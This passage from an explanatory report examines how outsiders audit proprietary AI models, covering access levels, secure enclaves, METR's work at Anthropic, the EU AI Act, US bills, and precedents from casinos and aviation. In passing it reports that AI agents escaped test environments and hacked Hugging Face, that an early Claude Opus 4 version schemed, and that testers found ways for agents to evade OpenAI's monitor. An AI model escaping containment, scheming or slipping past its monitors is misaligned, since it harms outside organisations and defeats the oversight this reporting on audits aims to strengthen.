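More access also makes leaks more damaging. An outsider can work out details of a model's design, such as its size, from the probabilities behind its answers. Some kinds of internal data would let an attacker rebuild parts of the weights. Examiners who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how between them. Casper and colleagues reply that rivals regularly hire each other's researchers, so employees may be the greater risk. This reply is good for know-how but weaker for weights, because a company can't take back a stolen copy.

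Even with full access, examiners can explain only part of what a model does. Researchers have traced in detail how networks perform simple tasks, but they can't yet do this for an entire large model, and some backdoors are provably impossible to find in practice. An examiner who has the weights can check more than one who can only send queries, but may still miss problems.

Charnock and colleagues suggest giving examiners more access when the stakes are higher. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, while a model with much greater abilities would justify grey-box access. White-box access would suit an extraordinary advance or a release that depends on the examiners' results.

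### Examining without publishing

Examiners in several industries already study secrets without making them public. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries who visit nuclear sites. Financial auditors read confidential accounts under contracts with penalties for leaks, and American law also restricts their conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues want similar rules for AI examiners, who could work on a developer's premises with unrestricted access to the model and leave without a copy.

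Early attempts to examine software in secure rooms have run into problems. A court rejected the conditions that Cybergenetics set for reading its DNA program, and *The New York Times* lost some of its search results on a computer that OpenAI controlled. Both cases were lawsuits, where the two sides had little reason to help each other, but they show why the company being examined shouldn't set all the rules.

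Examiners could also work remotely by sending programs to the developer's servers, which would run them on the model and return the results without releasing the weights. OpenAI has offered ordinary customers a limited form of this by letting them fine-tune GPT-3.5 without receiving its weights. A developer could go further by giving examiners a mock model to practise on and then running their finished tests on the real one. Casper and colleagues say that nobody has yet designed a service that is flexible enough for a rigorous audit and also prevents people from rebuilding the model from its answers.

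Two other methods would reduce how much the two sides need to trust each other. One is a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer that even the machine's owner can't look into. The developer loads the weights, the examiner loads the test questions, and only the agreed result comes out. The developer never sees the questions, so it can't train the next model on them.

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The developer publishes a digital fingerprint of the weights, which would change if the weights did. It then runs the test and produces a proof that a model with this fingerprint gave the test answers. The examiner can check the proof without seeing the weights. If the developer also proves that its public service runs a model with the same fingerprint, customers know they are using the model the examiner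 tested.

Neither method is ready for routine use on the largest models. Charnock and colleagues report that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once, and that both techniques probably need to become more efficient. Both would also protect only the test as designed, without correcting its flaws. A zero-knowledge proof would have confirmed that Volkswagen's cars passed their laboratory emissions tests, even though they polluted more on the road.

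## Who examines proprietary AI systems, and under what rules

Pistono and Yampolskiy were close to right when they complained in 2016 that no outsiders screened closed AI work. The main outside examiners all began later. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, started in 2022 as a project inside another non-profit. Apollo Research opened in London in 2023, and the British and American governments set up testing institutes soon afterwards. The companies' own safety teams still do most of the screening.

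| Examiner | Who pays | Access | Freedom to publish | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own teams | The developer | Nearly everything | The company decides | They advise; executives or directors decide |
| METR | Donors; developers supply free use of their models | From early versions of a model up to employee-level access at Anthropic | States its own conclusions; developers can remove confidential details | None |
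| Apollo Research | Philanthropists and commercial clients | Mostly prompts to early versions of a model | Publishes its own research; developers often summarise its tests in their release reports | None |
| UK AI Security Institute | British taxpayers | What developers agree to, often before release | Publishes selected results | None |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST | American taxpayers | What developers agree to, often before release | Subject to the White House, which told it in 2026 to stop publishing assessments | None of its own |

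The companies' own teams see the most of a proprietary model, but they work for people who want to sell it. Several developers have written rules about when they will withhold a model. In the first such policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards before any of its models reached the third. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had still not written the detailed warning signs it had promised for the fourth. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the new one set broad thresholds for the fourth level. The revision may have been sensible, but a company that writes its own rules can loosen them before they constrain it.

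In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's models and published the results. Competitors have the skill to do such testing and little reason to be lenient. But the two companies tested only models that were already public, so the results came too late to affect those models' release.

### The terms METR works under

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it examines, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR reports that by August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to their models and let it use them for free, including for its own research.

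Control over what evaluators publish is harder to settle. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* found that as late as 5 October both companies were privately seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, fearing that an evaluator might carry trade secrets to a competitor. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

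Ten days later Anthropic announced better terms for METR. Six METR employees got company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk staff, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluator, with only METR in the top one. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, is in the lowest tier, where it does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval.

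Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can demand that METR remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what was removed. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks.

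Anthropic's arrangement with METR is weaker than bank examination. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. The six people with employee-level access at Anthropic receive as many documents as an employee does, and Krell expects them to spend most of their time keeping up. Anthropic also invited METR and chose the terms, whereas a bank can't legally ask its examiners to leave.

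METR has nevertheless criticised its hosts in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the section on AI doing AI research didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

Needing a company's invitation may also influence what examiners publish. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, went to OpenAI to investigate. They had planned to spend two days there but needed six, over three visits, because they noticed gaps in the records and got a fuller set only on the last visit. They stood by their findings, but told readers that they had worried about deterring companies from inviting outsiders after a serious incident, and that this worry had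 affected what they chose to write and remove. Few examiners admit this, but any who need an invitation probably feel the same pressure.

### Advice without a veto

Apollo Research specialises in testing whether models deceive people. In 2025 it tested an early version of Claude Opus 4, found that it schemed much more than its predecessors, and advised Anthropic against releasing that version, even internally. Anthropic published the advice in its release report, said it had largely fixed the problem, and released a later version. The system worked in that the warning reached both the company and the public, but Apollo could only have objected if Anthropic had ignored it.

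The UK AI Security Institute has also examined Anthropic's models, and G4Media's *„Cred că mă testați”* reports that the institute tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 alongside Apollo. The institute isn't a regulator, and neither it nor CAISI certifies that models are safe. CAISI's parent, the Commerce Department, showed in June that it could take two of Anthropic's models off the market with an export-control letter, but no law connects that power to CAISI's testing.

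### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

If AI systems do much of the research that produces better AI systems, dangerous abilities could arrive sooner than anybody has prepared for. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff investigated how much of this research AI systems were doing at Anthropic. The company showed them test scores for unreleased models, figures on training efficiency and computing power, headcounts, staff surveys and data on its spending to run AI agents. METR staff also interviewed about 15 employees, but not on the most sensitive topics. Anthropic refused a few requests.

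METR's main measurement used an index in which Anthropic combines its models' scores on many tests. The index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. Weighing this with the other evidence, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

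METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. It also attributed most of the current speed-up to AI, but that conclusion is less certain. On average, employees using the best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR has good reason to distrust such estimates, because experienced programmers in its own 2025 experiment thought AI tools had made them 20% faster when they had taken 19% longer.

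METR also listed reasons why the headline figure could be wrong. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on vaguer work. Anthropic's early progress may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. But some growth rates had risen again recently, so the average since October 2025 could understate the current speed. METR saw no obstacle likely to halt progress within a year, but its view of the obstacles had changed several times as new data arrived.

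METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under the agreement for this project, Anthropic could remove any information that wasn't already public, a much wider right than it kept in October for METR's resident team. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its conclusions, say that they depended on removed material, and list in general terms the kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

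Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but argued that an exact account of what was driving the speed-up was commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

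This is a better reason for secrecy than most companies have, but secrecy also served Anthropic's commercial interest in the month it planned to sell shares to the public. Readers can't tell how much of the missing material each motive explains. METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal, because much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations and researchers on both sides were unsure how to combine it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report. A committee could read it behind closed doors, and competitors would learn nothing unless someone leaked it.

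Even with the cuts, the examination added information that Anthropic hadn't published. In a separate review, METR compared the public and private versions of the company's August risk report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration. On 10 November Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met its own safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have announced this without METR, but investors could at least compare two accounts.

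### Models that only employees use

The systems behind the speed-up at Anthropic were not publicly available. METR identified three of them by the code names Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and Anthropic finished training them between July and October. An outsider who tested only public models would have missed these systems and much of the evidence that progress had sped up.

Most safety testing still happens shortly before a public release. But a model can do harm while its makers use it to write code or run experiments, and the models that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test. METR (2026) told its supporters in June that periodically assessing a whole company looked much more promising than examining one model at its launch. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had just let METR do this for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk that AI agents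 inside the companies might escape their control. METR reported that the companies had removed nothing from the report that was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marked in the text.

METR has also tried to get past the systems that companies use to monitor their agents. One employee each from METR and Redwood spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system and published the results in October. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitor, and discovered that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. They could not have found this gap by prompting the public version of ChatGPT. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to those runs.

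### What companies disclose without an inspector

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Six companies appear in all three editions.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
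| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |

Scores fell in 2025 partly because the researchers rewrote many of the questions and made them stricter. The companies' ranking is more informative, because in any given year all six faced the same questions. Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places to the bottom two. Much of the rise in 2024 came from companies that disclosed new facts when the researchers contacted them, which suggests that some of their earlier silence was due to carelessness rather than policy.

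A high score means that a company has disclosed a lot, but its disclosures may not have been checked. METR, an outside evaluator, has checked a great deal but can disclose little of what it learned. The public needs some disclosure from companies and some checking by outsiders.

### What the European Union can demand

Developers can refuse METR, but they would find it harder to refuse the European Commission, which has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents. If these don't settle whether a company is complying, or if the Commission suspects a large-scale risk, it can examine the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the model and its source code. It can order a company to reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model in Europe. It can also fine companies up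 to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

However, the Act exempts research, testing or development on a model before the developer puts it on the market, and developers may rely on this exemption. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain models during testing, after both disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover this kind of testing.

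The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, which favours the Commission because Hugging Face's servers were a real-world system. OpenAI could reply that the exclusion covers only trials that a company deliberately runs in the outside world, not experiments that reach it by accident. The Commission might have an easier case with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, which OpenAI had released to selected partners in June. It would still have to show that this release put the model on the European market. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as this month.

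If the lawyers are right, European inspectors can examine a model once it is for sale but have little authority over one that only its makers use. California's SB 53 partly fills this gap. It requires large developers to write regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models in internal use and send them to the state's emergency office. The summaries are kept out of public records.

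### Promises and bills in the United States

American policy relies mainly on promises. On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company is to have controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that makes sure the company fixes the problems that the team and auditor find.

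Trump called the accord "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that it contains no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". That is a fair summary, although the signatories also agreed in writing that an outsider should examine them, and critics can hold them to that.

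Members of Congress have proposed stronger rules, but none is law yet. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could have models evaluated and block dangerous ones.

- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, in its revised form, sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a company releases an advanced model.
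- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

An approval rule like Schiff's would give somebody outside the company the veto that METR and Apollo lack, but it applies at release, when a model may already have been in use inside the company for months. Resident evaluators could also see models before release. Congress, not the company, would give them access, so they wouldn't need to worry about being invited back. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start only after 18 months. At its recent pace, Anthropic would by then have made about as much progress as it would have made in three years at its pace before October 2025.

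### Lawsuits

A plaintiff whose case survives the early stages can demand internal documents and question employees under oath. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI revealed a 52-page memo in which Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, accused Sam Altman of a pattern of lying. No safety evaluator had reported anything similar, because evaluators mostly examine models rather than the people who decide what to do with them.

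On 14 October eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, following Florida in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, Tech Policy Press reported. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users. State prosecutors can afford a long case, and their lawsuits against the tobacco companies in the 1990s ended with the publication of millions of pages of internal files. Lawsuits are a good way to find out what went wrong, although a company can settle early or persuade a judge to seal what it hands over. They are a poor way to prevent harm because the evidence can come out too late, as it did for smokers who died during the decades when the tobacco companies hid their research.

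### Slot machines

Nevada has inspected the secret software in slot machines for decades without publishing it. A company that wants to sell a slot machine there needs a licence and must submit the machine's program, including the source code written for it. State engineers or a registered private laboratory check that the random number generator is fair and that the machine pays back at least 75% of what players bet. The state can refuse a machine. State agents later visit casinos and compare a digital fingerprint of the installed software with that of the approved version.

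In the scheme's best-known failure, Ronald Harris, who tested machines for the state, tampered with the equipment his colleagues used for inspections, so that checking a slot machine secretly rigged it to pay out after a certain sequence of coins. Police caught Harris in 1995, after an accomplice tried to collect a $100,000 keno prize in Atlantic City. Harris had predicted the winning numbers from his knowledge of how such games generate them. AI companies therefore have reason to worry about what examiners might do with their secrets, though Nevada kept its inspections after the scandal and its manufacturers are still in business.

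Inspectors could examine an agent program much as they do a slot machine, because the program's permission rules are ordinary code with a definite purpose. They could also check the fingerprints of model weights. The rest of the scheme works badly for models, because it relies on a slot machine having one job and a numerical legal standard for doing it properly. No inspector can write down the correct behaviour of a model that answers questions about everything.

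### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation shows what can happen when an inspector relies on the manufacturer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new type of airliner, but has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could automatically push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Two MAX aircraft crashed after faulty readings triggered MCAS, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

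Early in the approval process, Boeing told the FAA that MCAS could move the horizontal part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees so that the software could also work at low speed, and key FAA officials didn't learn of the change. Boeing also persuaded the agency to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA had the legal power to demand every line of code, but it had delegated so much that its own staff didn't know which questions to ask.

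In a 2016 internal survey of the Boeing employees who did the checking for the FAA, 39% of respondents reported feeling undue pressure. In 2020, Congress responded to the crashes by requiring the FAA to approve these employees individually and by penalising managers who interfere with them. AI developers' safety teams have no comparable protection under federal law, and the White House accord would make such teams two of its four layers of control.

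The FAA had delegated the work to save staff and money. Its acting head told senators in 2019 that doing all of it in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year.

### The board that Pistono and Yampolskiy wanted

None of these examiners reads research proposals before the work starts, as Pistono and Yampolskiy wanted their board to do. The closest precedent comes from biology. In 1974 the American National Institutes of Health set up a committee on gene splicing, and its 1976 guidelines required advance approval for the riskiest experiments. Private companies weren't bound by the rules, but many followed them. The committee relaxed the rules as the experiments turned out safer than feared.

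Biologists could state which gene they meant to put into which organism. An AI company would state how much data and computing power it planned to use, and nobody can reliably derive a model's abilities from that. Even good experts get surprised by finished work. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic. A board in 2016 would also have struggled to see which proposals were dangerous, since the 2017 paper that led to today's language models was about translating between languages. Lack of expertise is therefore the most serious objection to a board that judges proposals, but it is less serious for a board that keeps returning to a company to examine what it has built.

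Delay is a weaker objection in this case, because Pistono and Yampolskiy wanted the board to slow things down. Amodei also called in September for developers to improve their models more slowly. People who expect great benefits from AI will still see every month of review as a loss, and a board in one country may let another country take the lead. In practice, examination is also slow compared with AI development. METR needed 11 weeks to assess one question at one company, and Anthropic finished training two new models in roughly that period.

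The industry could also gain influence over a board, because nearly everyone who understands frontier models has worked for the companies that make them, hopes to, or needs their permission to study them. Governments aren't neutral either, as the silencing of CAISI showed. A group that meant to build a malevolent AI wouldn't submit a proposal, so a board would also need inspectors who could find unannounced projects, for example by tracking large purchases of AI chips.

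Economists have tested one remedy for captured auditors. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire and pay the firms that measured their pollution, and the firms routinely reported readings just under the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories were instead assigned auditors by lottery. These auditors were paid a fixed rate from a common fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The lottery-assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories cut their pollution. A similar scheme for AI would take the choice of evaluator away from the developer, but a lottery needs several competent candidates. METR is so far the only organisation that Anthropic has admitted to its top tier.
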